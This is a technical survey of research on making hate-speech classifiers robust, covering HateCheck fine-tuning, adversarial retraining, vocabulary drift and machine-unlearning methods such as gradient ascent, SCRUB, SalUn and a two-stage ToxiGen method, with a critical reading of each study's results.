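Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck to test classifiers, but its posts can also serve as counterexamples for training. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on ordinary tweets alone, on HateCheck alone, or on tweets and then HateCheck. The tweets came from the two collections that Röttger and colleagues had used. The two models trained only on tweets had macro F1 scores of 69.7 and 71.7 on ordinary tweets, close to the original results.

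This procedure is simpler than adversarial training, since nobody searched for phrasings that fooled these particular models and the second stage left out the ordinary tweets. But it shows how far a hate-speech classifier generalises from counterexamples.

Because a random split puts the same templates in the training and test data, Luz de Araujo and Roth also held out whole kinds of post. They divided the suite in four ways:

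- a random half of the posts for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing;
- every post from one functionality (one of HateCheck's 29 kinds of post) held out, in 29 versions;
- every post about one identity group held out, in seven versions;
- every post from one class of functionalities held out, in 11 versions.

In the last three schemes, the models trained on half of the posts that remained. The difference between holding out a functionality and holding out a class is important because a model trained without the functionality "hate as a negated positive statement" still trains on negated hateful statements and can learn something about "not" from them, while a model trained without the whole negation class trains on neither kind of statement.

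The table compares models trained on tweets and then on HateCheck with models trained on tweets alone. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra training had no effect.

| Test posts | Change after training on HateCheck | p, smaller tweet collection | p, larger tweet collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New posts, all functionalities seen in training | accuracy rose | below .001 | below .001 |
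| Held-out functionality | accuracy rose | below .001 | below .001 |
| Held-out identity group | accuracy rose | below .001 | below .001 |
| Held-out class | accuracy fell slightly | .723 | .174 |
| Ordinary tweets from the model's own collection | macro F1 fell | below .001 | below .001 |
| Ordinary tweets from the other collection | macro F1 fell | below .001 | .020 |

Luz de Araujo and Roth plotted the accuracies but did not give the exact figures, so the direction of these changes is clearer than their size. The gap between familiar and held-out posts was smallest for identity groups, larger for functionalities and largest for classes.

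The result for identity groups is the least surprising. HateCheck uses the same templates for all seven groups, so a model that has learned "[GROUP] are scum" from six of them only has to generalize to a seventh name. The result for functionalities is more encouraging because each functionality has its own templates, but the gain disappeared when related functionalities were also held out. The small decline on held-out classes could easily be chance (p = .723 and .174), so the study shows neither harm nor benefit there.

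Even the gains may be slightly overstated. The models never trained on the held-out posts, but Luz de Araujo and Roth used half of those posts to help choose the learning rate, batch size and number of training passes.

The worse performance on ordinary tweets is the most serious finding for a platform, and some individual tweets suggest why it happened. Luz de Araujo and Roth looked for the posts whose scores had changed most. One was a harmless request for a scholarship, typed with a space between every letter. The model gave the correct label a probability of 98.46% before training on HateCheck and 1.39% afterwards. Every HateCheck post with spaces inside its words is hateful, and the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. For a boastful tweet with a violent metaphor, the probability fell from 98.18% to 0.35%, probably because all of HateCheck's threats are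 hateful.

Retraining improved the predictions for other tweets. The probability of the correct label rose from 4.76% to 99.75% for a hateful tweet with a misspelt slur, and from 21.35% to 98.42% for one that called men disgusting, although men are not among HateCheck's seven groups. The researchers picked these examples because they were extreme, so they don't show how common each kind of change was. They do show that fixing errors on altered spelling requires harmless posts with altered spelling, which HateCheck lacks.

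### Keeping ordinary data in the mix

The second stage of that experiment contained no ordinary tweets, which may explain much of the damage. Training only on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before because its shared weights change to suit the new material and nothing in the loss preserves the earlier learning.

A year later, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested the obvious remedy on three other tasks in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023). They used BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, and to find the answer to a question in a passage. After normal training, they trained each model further, either on a suite of functional tests alone or on the suite mixed with the model's original data. The table gives the scores on ordinary test data.

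| Task and measure | Before the suite | After the suite alone | After the suite and ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 91.74% | 82.34% | 90.83% |
| Matching questions, accuracy | 91.28% | 89.36% | 91.79% |
| Reading comprehension, exact answers | 84.58% | 3.82% | 83.41% |

The film-review test had only 436 sentences, so the difference between 91.74% and 90.83% is four sentences, while the drop to 82.34% is 41. Reading comprehension collapsed because some tests in that suite check only that a typing error in the question leaves the answer unchanged, and a model can pass them by always giving the same useless answer, such as the first word of the passage. Some models did this on ordinary questions too, while still passing nearly all the tests that had a definite right answer.

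Mixing in ordinary data helped generalisation less. Luz de Araujo and Roth combined each model's score on ordinary data with its average pass rate on the suite, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. For film reviews, mixed training raised this combined score from 72.9 to 93.9 on familiar functionalities, 90.0 on held-out ones and 80.4 on held-out classes. For matching questions, it rose from 74.7 to 94.3, 79.2 and 75.9. For reading comprehension, it rose from 67.6 to 89.8 and 68.2, but fell to 63.5 on held-out classes. A developer who tested only on familiar functionalities would have seen a gain of about 20 points in every task.

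Training on a functionality closely related to the held-out one can also make a model worse at the held-out one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on only one of these patterns tended to apply that pattern's label to both, and did worse on the other than a model trained on neither. A classifier trained on only one side of HateCheck's contrasting pairs runs the same risk.

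More recent work on natural language inference supports keeping the old data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that training ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, on counterexamples alone cut its accuracy on the original data from 89.4% to 84.1%. When each pass through the counterexamples also included a fresh, balanced sample of the original data, accuracy fell only to 88.4%. In both cases the model classified every example correctly in 81.0% of the groups of contrasting examples, so including the old data did not reduce robustness.

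The best proportions are less clear. *VAULT* (2025), a system that uses a language model to write new adversarial examples for the same task, reached its best accuracy of 92.60% with a ratio of one to four. Its formula defines this as one original example for every four adversarial ones, but its discussion of the results reverses the ratio. A developer would have to find the right mixture by trial. None of these later experiments used hate speech, but the reason for mixing applies to any classifier that keeps training the same weights.

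### From ironic tweets to hateful ones

Omar and Mohaisen tested a BERT model for hate speech, a RoBERTa model for offensive tweets, and another hate-speech model that they call CNERG. They used three sets of tweets from the TweetEval benchmark, labelled for irony, hate and offensive language. They first attacked the models on all three sets with a program that replaced important words. They then retrained the models on the irony tweets together with adversarial phrasings of them, and attacked the retrained models on the hate and offensive tweets. Because the retraining and the final attacks used different sets of tweets, the experiment is not evidence that adversarial training wears off, though readers could easily take it for that.

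| Tweets | Model | Ordinary accuracy before retraining | Adversarial accuracy before retraining | Adversarial accuracy after retraining on irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | RoBERTa | 87.39% | 14.94% | 70.11% |
| Irony | BERT | 92.63% | 12.67% | 78.35% |
| Irony | CNERG | 79.17% | 11.00% | 62.98% |
| Hate | RoBERTa | 86.98% | 11.98% | 18.89% |
| Hate | BERT | 89.12% | 13.36% | 21.67% |
| Hate | CNERG | 74.34% | 11.86% | 17.45% |
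| Offensive | RoBERTa | 88.00% | 6.84% | 12.92% |
| Offensive | BERT | 90.57% | 7.98% | 16.65% |
| Offensive | CNERG | 81.98% | 4.58% | 11.83% |

Adversarial accuracy on irony rose from 11–15% to 63–78%, but it reached only 17–22% and 12–17% on the other two sets. Learning to withstand rewordings of ironic tweets evidently gives a classifier little protection against rewordings of hateful ones.

Omar and Mohaisen attribute this to a shift in the data. They argue that adversarial examples protect only the current version of a model, and that new data will erode this protection. They define the right test for this, which compares an updated model's loss on the new data with its loss on the old adversarial phrasings, but they report no results from it. They never trained the repaired models on something else and then attacked them on irony again, so their results show poor transfer from one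 dataset to another but don't establish whether the models forgot anything.

The change of dataset also changed the task, and a model retrained to recognise irony may have become worse at recognising hate, even in unaltered tweets. Omar and Mohaisen don't report ordinary accuracy after the retraining, so a reader can't tell how much of BERT's 78% error rate on attacked hate tweets comes from the attack. They also don't measure fairness between groups.

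The two sets of results may also come from different kinds of test. Omar and Mohaisen split a set of adversarial phrasings in two, retrained on one part and tested on the other. If the high scores on irony come from that test, they were measured on phrasings that existed before the retraining, and such tests tend to overstate a repair. The low scores on hate seem to come from new attacks on the retrained models. Some of the gap could then be due to this difference in testing.

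Omar and Mohaisen say they used 200 adversarial examples in each run. With that many examples, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about seven points for the difference between two runs on hate tweets. The gains on those tweets were 5.6 points for CNERG, 6.9 for RoBERTa and 8.3 for BERT, so only BERT's is clearly larger than its margin. The gains on offensive tweets, 6.1 to 8.7 points, are all slightly larger than their margins. Since all six changes were increases, a little of the robustness probably transferred.

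These margins are doubtful because they assume 200 examples, and 21.67% of 200 is 43.34, which isn't a whole number. The percentages may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of tweets, and nobody can calculate the true margins without knowing which.

The same limit appears when the attack changes but the task stays the same. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares several forms of adversarial training on models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Two common forms use gradients to choose harmful changes, either to the numbers that represent the text or to individual tokens. Neither reliably helped against attackers who inserted extra content into a text, and in the ranking models, stronger training sometimes coincided with weaker resistance to insertion. Similarly, training a hate-speech classifier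 on swapped words may not reliably protect it against users who pad hateful posts with friendly words.

### Rounds of human-written counterexamples

A program that swaps synonyms produces only a small part of what a determined user might write. People can also use sarcasm, coded names or a reversed compliment, and they can usually tell whether the meaning has stayed the same. In 2019, Emily Dinan and colleagues used human writers in a procedure called "build it, break it, fix it". According to Omar and Mohaisen, Dinan's team trained a classifier to detect toxic language, asked people to write messages that fooled it, and retrained it on those messages. The retrained classifier was harder to fool.

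In 2021, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech over four rounds, training a new RoBERTa model after each. Repeating the procedure brings it closer to the objective of adversarial training, since the writers in each later round attack a classifier that has already learned from the earlier tricks. But it also fills the training data with posts written to defeat one particular model, and those posts may be unlike what users normally write.

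Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested all four of Vidgen's models on other material, along with 16 more language models and moderation services. In the first test, they calculated macro F1 for each year of Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and averaged the results. The second test used 341 pairs of sentences, where one sentence had a recently coined word and the other had an older word or phrase with the same meaning. They counted how often a model classified the two sentences differently.

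| Model | Macro F1, Reddit posts by year | Verdict changed by a new word | Macro F1, sentences with new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.598 | 3.5% | 0.645 |
| After round 2 | 0.553 | 5.9% | 0.593 |
| After round 3 | 0.564 | 5.0% | 0.544 |
| After round 4 | 0.592 | 6.5% | 0.574 |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that repeated adversarial training doesn't help models cope with changing language. The later rounds brought no visible benefit here, but the evidence that they did harm is weaker. On the Reddit posts, the models from rounds 1 and 4 perform almost equally well. In the second test, the difference between 3.5% and 6.5% is about ten sentence pairs, which could be chance. The first model had also trained on a round of human attacks, so the comparison includes no model without adversarial training.

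The three extra rounds may still have made the classifier harder to fool on purpose, as intended. Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured performance on ordinary Reddit posts and new vocabulary, and a classifier can become more resistant to deliberate evasion without improving on either. A developer who also wants that resistance has to test for it separately.

### When the language changes

Even after a successful repair, a classifier will encounter words coined later. According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), people who post abuse keep inventing slurs for particular groups, so filters based on fixed word lists miss new abuse and flag words whose meaning has softened. *HALTT* (2026), a project to trace hateful vocabulary over more than a century, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers were far less accurate on posts written long before or after their training data.

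Hatevolution seems to show the same decline. Between 2017 and 2022, the F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.42 to 0.33 for the round 1 model, from 0.51 to 0.37 for the round 4 model, and from 0.76 to 0.60 for GPT-4o, the best model overall. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings of words. One of their examples is "gammon", which went from meaning a kind of ham to being a political insult.

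Part of the decline has a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts made up a smaller share of the test data in 2022 than in 2017. One small model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post non-hateful. A model that does this has an F1 score of 2s/(1 + s) on the non-hateful label, where s is the share of posts that are non-hateful. Its score was 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022, so the share of hateful posts fell from roughly 50% to 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags, and its F1 for hate falls even if its error rates on hateful and non-hateful posts stay the same. For example, the F1 for hate of a classifier that catches half of the hateful posts and wrongly flags a fifth of the others would drop from 0.59 to 0.50. The same change would raise the scores for non-hateful posts, which did rise for most models.

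Most of the Reddit posts were also older than Vidgen's models, so the study is better evidence of how the models handle text from a different source than of how well a 2021 repair works on later slang. To test the repair on later slang, a developer should collect new posts after the repair and compare miss rates and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on how common hate is.

### When training continues

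The second stage of the HateCheck experiment trained a model on counterexamples after it had learned from ordinary posts. A platform that updates its repaired classifier every few months with newly labelled posts does the reverse. If training on counterexamples alone can damage performance on ordinary posts, training on ordinary posts alone could plausibly weaken the repair.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this than Omar and Mohaisen did. They trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and attacked its hate speech detection after the first stage and again after the last. The attack, A2T, uses gradients to find the important words and replaces them with synonyms. They ran the experiment once with only the original data and once with adversarial samples making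 up 10% of the training data.

| Training | Stage | Ordinary accuracy on hate speech | Successful attacks | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | after hate speech | 78.1% | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Original data only | after two more tasks | 69.9% | 21.6% | 55.0% |
| With adversarial samples | after hate speech | 75.8% | 33.9% | 50.3% |
| With adversarial samples | after two more tasks | 69.8% | 25.3% | 52.5% |

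In the second half of the table, the attack success rate fell for both models, and by slightly more for the one that had trained on no adversarial samples. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Turbal and colleagues' view that early exposure to adversarial examples builds lasting resistance. It likely occurred because the success rate covers only posts that the model classifies correctly before the attack. As ordinary accuracy fell by six to eight points, the models probably began misclassifying the borderline posts first, and those are the easiest to attack. Accuracy under attack, which also counts posts misclassified before the attack, barely changed for either model.

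For hate speech, the model trained on adversarial samples was easier to attack at both stages than the one trained without them, so there was no repair to track over time. The adversarial samples also seem to have been present at every stage, whereas a platform's later updates might contain none. On gender bias, the last task, the samples did help, reducing the rate of successful attacks at the end from 33.1% to 26.4%.

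The main experiment in the same paper suggests that training history can affect a model's vulnerability to attacks even when its accuracy barely changes. Turbal and colleagues compared models trained on only 600 examples of a task with models that had first trained on 12,000 examples of a related one. For hate speech, BERT's accuracy was about the same with the longer history (78.7% against 77.5%), but successful attacks rose from 49.0% to 51.5%. For RoBERTa they rose from 43.1% to 46.9%. These increases are small, but attacks became more successful in 11 of 12 comparisons for BERT and all 12 for RoBERTa. The larger GPT-2 and BERT models generally showed smaller increases, while the results for models with billions of parameters were mixed. None of these models had been repaired beforehand, so the finding is about vulnerability in general.

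A direct test of a repair's durability needs a control, an unrepaired copy of the classifier that receives the same updates. In a hypothetical example, a repair raises a classifier's adversarial accuracy from 15% to 65%. After six months of ordinary updates, its accuracy under a fresh attack is 40%. The unrepaired copy has risen to 25% because some of the new posts happened to help. The benefit of the repair has therefore shrunk from 50 points to 15. Without the copy, the developer would have compared 40% with the original 15% and credited the repair with 25 points. The developer should also check ordinary accuracy at each stage, so that a general decline isn't mistaken for greater resistance.

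The simplest precaution is to keep the counterexamples and include a sample of them in every update. The experiments with film reviews and language inference showed that a sample of old data protects what a model learned from it, and there is no obvious reason why this would work for ordinary posts but not adversarial ones. The developer would still need to search for new phrasings from time to time, because the stored ones only protect against tricks she already knows.

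## Targeted forgetting in a trained classifier

A forgetting algorithm adjusts the weights of a trained classifier to weaken what the classifier learned from a forget set, ideally in much less time than retraining. Adversarial training, by contrast, keeps the old examples and adds new ones. In the formulas below, θ denotes the weights, η the step size, L_f the average loss on the forget set with its original labels, and L_r the average loss on the retain set.

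### Training on the retain set alone

The simplest method continues ordinary training but leaves out the forget set:

θ ← θ − η∇L_r(θ).

Fine-tuning on only the retained posts doesn't directly push against the examples to be forgotten, so it relies on catastrophic forgetting. But a classifier that already fits the retained posts has small gradients on them, so its weights may hardly move. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure in an image generator, which still produced aeroplanes after fine-tuning on everything else. In a hate-speech classifier, the retained posts can even reinforce the old mistake, since friendly posts about a group may keep training the classifier to treat the group's name as a sign of harmlessness.

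More aggressive training can make a classifier forget, but it damages other abilities. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier for five more passes over CIFAR-100 with the rocket pictures removed. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 76.3% to 64.1%. A model retrained from scratch without rockets scored 72.8% on those other classes.

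### Gradient ascent and relabelling

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the loss instead of lowering it:

θ ← θ + η∇L_f(θ).

Relabelling gives the forget set new labels and trains on those in the usual direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ),

where L_new is the loss on the forget set with the new labels. Developers often choose a wrong label at random. A classifier with two labels has only one alternative, so relabelling then means training on the opposite label.

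The two rules behave very differently in the two-label case. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to a post's old label, and z the score behind it, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss on the old label is −log p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p). The loss on the opposite label is −log(1 − p), with slope p. If training could adjust z directly, one step would change it by

−η(1 − p) under gradient ascent, and −ηp under relabelling.

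When the probability p of the old label is 0.95, the ascent step is 0.05η and the relabelling step is 0.95η. At p = 0.05, they are 0.95η and 0.05η. Ascent starts slowly because a classifier that is confident in the old label has almost no loss on it and hence almost no gradient. It speeds up as p falls and never stops by itself. Relabelling starts fast and slows down as the new label becomes more probable.

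With η = 0.1, ascent takes about 210 steps to lower p from 0.95 to 0.5, and relabelling takes about 40. From 0.5 to 0.05, ascent takes about 40 steps and relabelling about 210, so both reach 0.05 after about 250 steps. After another 250, p is about 0.02 with relabelling but below one in a trillion with ascent. In a real network, those extra steps keep changing weights used to classify other posts, long after the classifier's decision on the forgotten post has flipped. A developer who uses ascent has to stop it early or cap the loss.

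The built-in stopping point of relabelling may be the wrong one. When Foster and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 without photographs of the sea, one kind of scene within a broader label, it still classified 91.5% of them correctly because it had learned enough from the other scenes. After relabelling with random wrong labels instead, the figure was 46.8%. For a vision transformer, the figures were 95.1% after retraining and 21.4% after relabelling. Relabelling had taught both models to misclassify many photographs that they would have classified correctly if they had never trained on them. An outsider can sometimes detect such unnatural errors and infer what the owner tried to hide. Foster and colleagues, following earlier work, call this the Streisand effect.

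When the old labels were wrong and there are only two labels, switching each one to its opposite corrects it, so relabelling becomes ordinary training on corrected data. Choosing each new label by coin toss would lose this advantage, because the average step would be η(½ − p) and p would settle at 0.5.

### An early method for labels and features

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, took both kinds of step at once. Earlier unlearning methods removed complete records. Warnecke and colleagues wanted to correct one label or one feature in many records and leave the rest of each record alone. Their simpler update is

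θ ← θ − τ[Σ∇ℓ(corrected examples) − Σ∇ℓ(original examples)],

where τ is a small constant that the developer has to tune. It descends on the corrected version of each example and ascends on the original. For a flipped label in the two-label case, the two steps add up to p + (1 − p) = 1, so the push is the same however confident the classifier is. A more expensive version replaces τ with the inverse Hessian, as in an influence function, and needs no tuning.

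One test removed people's names from a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on 80% of 33,716 emails. Each word had its own weight, so setting a name's count to zero had the same effect on the score as removing that feature. Identity terms in a BERT classifier are harder to remove this way because each word affects the model's representations of all the others.

In another test, they swapped labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, which lowered a small neural network's accuracy by about ten points from 87%. They then corrected the labels and compared several repairs. With 2,500 swapped labels, both of their updates nearly restored the original accuracy, but so did one pass of plain fine-tuning on the corrected data. Fine-tuning and the simpler update each took about ten seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. With 10,000 swapped labels, neither fine-tuning nor either update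 fully restored the model.

Fine-tuning did much worse at erasing a secret. Warnecke and colleagues planted a telephone number in the text of a novel, trained a language model on that text, and tried to remove the number. One pass of fine-tuning on the corrected text often left the number easy to extract, but both of their updates made extraction impossible by their measure. Ordinary training on corrected data may therefore be enough to repair a classifier's behaviour even where it is inadequate for privacy.

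### Why similar posts move together

The calculation above treats each post's score as separate, but all the scores depend on the same weights. Suppose training adjusts only the final layer, where the score is z = w·h if we ignore the constant. A training step that lowers the score of a post with representation h changes w by −sh, for some positive s. That post's score changes by −s(h·h), and the score of any other post, with representation h′, changes by −s(h·h′). Posts that the encoder represents similarly therefore have their scores changed by similar amounts.

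In an invented example, a classifier gives an abusive post a 95% probability of being harmless, and the developer lowers this to 5% by reducing the post's score by 5.9. A friendly post about the same group starts at 99% harmless. If h·h = 1 and h·h′ = 0.9, its score drops by 5.3 and its probability of being harmless falls to 33%, so the classifier now flags it. A post about football, with h·h′ = 0.1, drops from 99% to 98%.

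Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They trained a vision transformer to sort celebrities' faces into four classes by sex and smile, then tried to make it forget some of the images in one class. Gradient ascent cut its accuracy on those training images from 98.9% to zero. It also cut accuracy on the remaining images of that class from 99.1% to zero, while accuracy on the other three classes stayed at 97.5%.

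For the retain set as a whole, the harm done by one small step of ascent is approximately

change in L_r = η ∇L_r · ∇L_f.

The inner product of the forget-loss gradient and the retain-loss gradient, ∇L_r, is positive when the two point in similar directions. According to *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026), this overlap is low when a model forgets a whole class, but high when it forgets a random 10% of its data or facts about invented people. The paper's method searches for weights with a higher forget loss only in directions at right angles to ∇L_r, so the inner product of each search direction with ∇L_r is zero.

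That condition protects only the average. A few adjacent posts contribute little to ∇L_r, so protecting them requires a separate gradient.

### Teacher and student

SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, uses the original classifier as a fixed "teacher" and trains a copy of it, the "student". Let d(x) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for example x. SCRUB adjusts the student's weights to

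minimise α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × L_r − (average d on the forget set).

The student should agree with the teacher on retained examples, still classify them correctly, and disagree with the teacher on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues had tried training the student only to disagree with the teacher on the forget set, but this damaged accuracy on retained data.

In the two-label case, if the teacher assigns the old label probability p₀ and the student assigns it p, the forgetting term changes z by η(p − p₀). This change is zero at first because the student begins as an exact copy of the teacher. Once noise or updates on the retain set separate the two models, the term drives p further from p₀ in whichever direction p has already moved. If p has risen slightly above p₀, the student becomes more confident in the old label. If p has fallen below p₀, the downward push grows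 towards ηp₀ and, as with gradient ascent, does not fade.

The typical failure comes from training a model to forget some examples and retain others at the same time. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss oscillated when they optimised both aims together, so their method, SCRUB, alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set, then finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage. The result still depends heavily on the model. Cheng and colleagues used SCRUB to make classifiers forget aquarium fish but keep four other kinds of fish. A vision transformer ended with 1.9% accuracy on the forgotten training pictures and almost 100% on the other fish. For a ResNet-18, the figures were 4.5% and 58.7%, and the second had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points across runs.

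Kurmanji and colleagues offer a version of their method for deletion requests, where the model should make errors on the forget set only as often as a retrained model would. This version saves a copy of the student after every pass. After the last pass, it measures the student's error on unseen examples that resemble the forget set, then restores the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. When the aim is to correct a labelling mistake, restoring an earlier copy could bring back part of the failure.

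### Changing only some of the weights

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most weights alone. Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method of Foster and colleagues, needs no training steps. It estimates how important each weight is to a set of data by averaging the square of the loss gradient for that weight, a quantity known as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Let Fᵢ be the importance of weight θᵢ to the forget set, and Dᵢ its importance to the whole training set. Then

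θᵢ ← min(λDᵢ/Fᵢ, 1) × θᵢ if Fᵢ > αDᵢ, and θᵢ stays the same otherwise.

The constant α determines which weights count as specialised, and λ determines how strongly the method shrinks them. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight whose importance is 40 for the forget set and 2 overall shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while a weight with importances of 15 and 2 doesn't change. The method altered only 1.7% of the weights to forget rockets in CIFAR-100.

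Selective synaptic dampening works best when some weights matter mainly to the forget set. If a classifier uses the same weights to recognise abuse of a group and friendly posts about it, a high α leaves the behaviour in place, while a low α damages recognition of both kinds of post. Foster and colleagues had to change the settings for photographs of faces because the people in them resembled one another more than the classes in their other data did. They also warn that repeated forgetting requests will eventually degrade the model, since nothing repairs the retained abilities between requests. Shrinking a weight weakens the old answer without teaching a new one, which limits the method's use for correcting wrong labels.

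SalUn selects weights too, but it retrains the selected ones. It computes the gradient of the forget loss at the original weights and builds a mask m, which is 1 for the weights with the largest gradients and 0 for the others. It then applies another unlearning method, usually random relabelling, through the mask:

θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where ⊙ means that each weight's gradient is multiplied by its own entry in the mask, and L is the loss of the chosen method. Fan and colleagues wanted a more stable method, having found that the performance of five older ones at forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10 did not predict their performance at 50%. For random deletions from CIFAR-10, they report that SalUn came within 0.2% of retraining.

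The method's weakness is that it selects weights by the size of their gradient on the forget set. A large gradient shows that a weight affects the forgotten examples, but not whether similar examples also depend on it. When they do, training on the relabelled forget set can still change predictions on both, even if only the selected weights are updated.

### Removing a whole label

Forgetting is easier when the unwanted examples make up a whole class. For example, a platform might remove the label "offensive" from a classifier that sorts posts into hateful, offensive and neither. *Delete and Retain* (Goel and Sridhar, 2025) studied forgetting a whole class with logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts, using two collections of news and newsgroup posts and one of encyclopedia entries.

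One method corrects the weights once. The weights should change by H⁻¹g, where g is the sum of the loss gradients over every example of the deleted class and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. This is the influence-function estimate for deleting a whole group. The method then disables the deleted label's output, so each document that used to receive that label gets the most probable remaining one.

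| Accuracy on the remaining classes | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBPedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all classes | 93.58% | 92.14% | 98.33% |
| Retrained without the class | 93.73% | 95.65% | 98.43% |
| Random relabelling | 83.45% | 84.58% | 88.46% |
| Goel and Sridhar's method | 93.15% | 95.04% | 97.55% |

The unlearned model gave documents from the deleted class the same new label as the retrained model 88 to 90% of the time. On DBPedia-14, unlearning took about 53 seconds, compared with 602 for retraining. The success rate of a membership inference attack on the deleted class fell close to chance. Random relabelling did badly because it scattered the deleted documents across labels that didn't fit them.

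It is unclear how much the correction to the weights contributed, because Goel and Sridhar did not test a model with its original weights and the deleted label switched off. That model would also send each document to its next-best label, and might match the retrained one nearly as well. The paper's final formula subtracts H⁻¹g from the weights, although the derivation requires adding it. Subtracting it would strengthen the deleted class's influence, so if the experiments followed the printed formula, the good accuracy must have come from switching off the label.

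Removing a class can't repair a two-label hate-speech classifier, because the classifier would then give every post the same label. Its failures occur within a class, where the examples to forget share a label, and often a topic, with the examples to keep.

### Forgetting mislabelled abuse in ToxiGen

Cheng and colleagues designed a text experiment around that situation using ToxiGen, a dataset of about 250,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 social groups, roughly half of them toxic. They relabeled every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people as "normal", so all sentences about this group had the same label. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 90% of the dataset for ten passes. The classifier labeled 78% of new toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal.

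They divided the training data into three sets:

- the forget set, which held the toxic sentences about LGBTQ people with the wrong label;
- the adjacent retain set, which held the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people;
- the remote retain set, which held all the sentences about other groups.

The aim was to make the classifier label the forget set as toxic without losing accuracy on the other two sets. By the earlier definitions, this is as much correction as forgetting.

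Their method has two stages. The opening stage is gradient ascent with a limit on collateral damage. Let c be the amount by which the loss on the remote set exceeds its original value. The method takes steps to

minimise −L_f + λc + (μ/2)c²,

and after each step it adds μc to λ. If the remote loss keeps rising, λ grows until protecting the remote set outweighs further forgetting. To stop ascent from running away, Cheng and colleagues capped the loss on each forgotten sentence at 5. A sentence stops contributing once the probability of its old label falls below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

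This stage leaves out the adjacent set, because that set's gradients conflict with those of the forget set. In the experiment with aquarium fish, this stage seems to have cut ResNet-18's training accuracy on the other fish to 0.1%.

The next stage repairs performance on the adjacent set. It computes the gradient of the adjacent loss, removes the components along the gradients of the forget and remote losses, and updates the model with the remainder. For small steps, this lowers the adjacent loss and barely changes the other two, as long as the remainder is not zero.

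An unchanged average loss can hide renewed failures. Suppose two forgotten sentences each have a loss of 3, so the classifier gives their old labels a probability of 5%. If the losses become 0.1 and 5.9, the average is still 3, but the classifier is again 90% sure of the old label for one of them. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern and added a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before and after the repair, pair them in order, and compute

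W₂² = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. In the example it is 2.9², or 8.4, although the average has not moved. The repair stage then protects an equal mixture of the average forget loss and this distance.

On the fish pictures, the penalty lowered accuracy on the forgotten training images from 18.9% to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on new pictures of the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%.

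The table gives the ToxiGen results. The forget-set columns show the share of toxic sentences that the classifier still labeled normal, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy. The test columns use new sentences of the same three kinds.

| Method | Forget, training | Adjacent, training | Remote, training | Forget, test | Adjacent, test | Remote, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biased model | 85.06 | 97.77 | 92.33 | 78.06 | 95.48 | 85.63 |
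| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 50.04 | 99.87 | 99.43 | 47.73 | 92.37 | 84.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.26 | 70.25 | 79.43 | 43.78 | 66.64 | 76.38 |
| ℓ₁-sparse | 45.64 | 86.33 | 80.46 | 46.31 | 85.87 | 79.52 |
| Munba | 51.09 | 99.31 | 90.06 | 49.27 | 93.53 | 85.36 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 67.78 | 91.83 | 90.76 | 86.90 | 86.90 | 84.51 |
| SCRUB | 56.15 | 91.95 | 84.79 | 57.67 | 90.65 | 80.00 |
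| SalUn | 13.66 | 60.80 | 85.30 | 12.42 | 57.59 | 81.06 |
| DELETE | 42.86 | 67.85 | 79.06 | 39.53 | 64.56 | 75.72 |
| GDR | 20.54 | 86.15 | 91.30 | 19.83 | 83.92 | 85.52 |
| Two-stage method | 11.95 | 88.88 | 92.73 | 14.29 | 85.86 | 85.23 |

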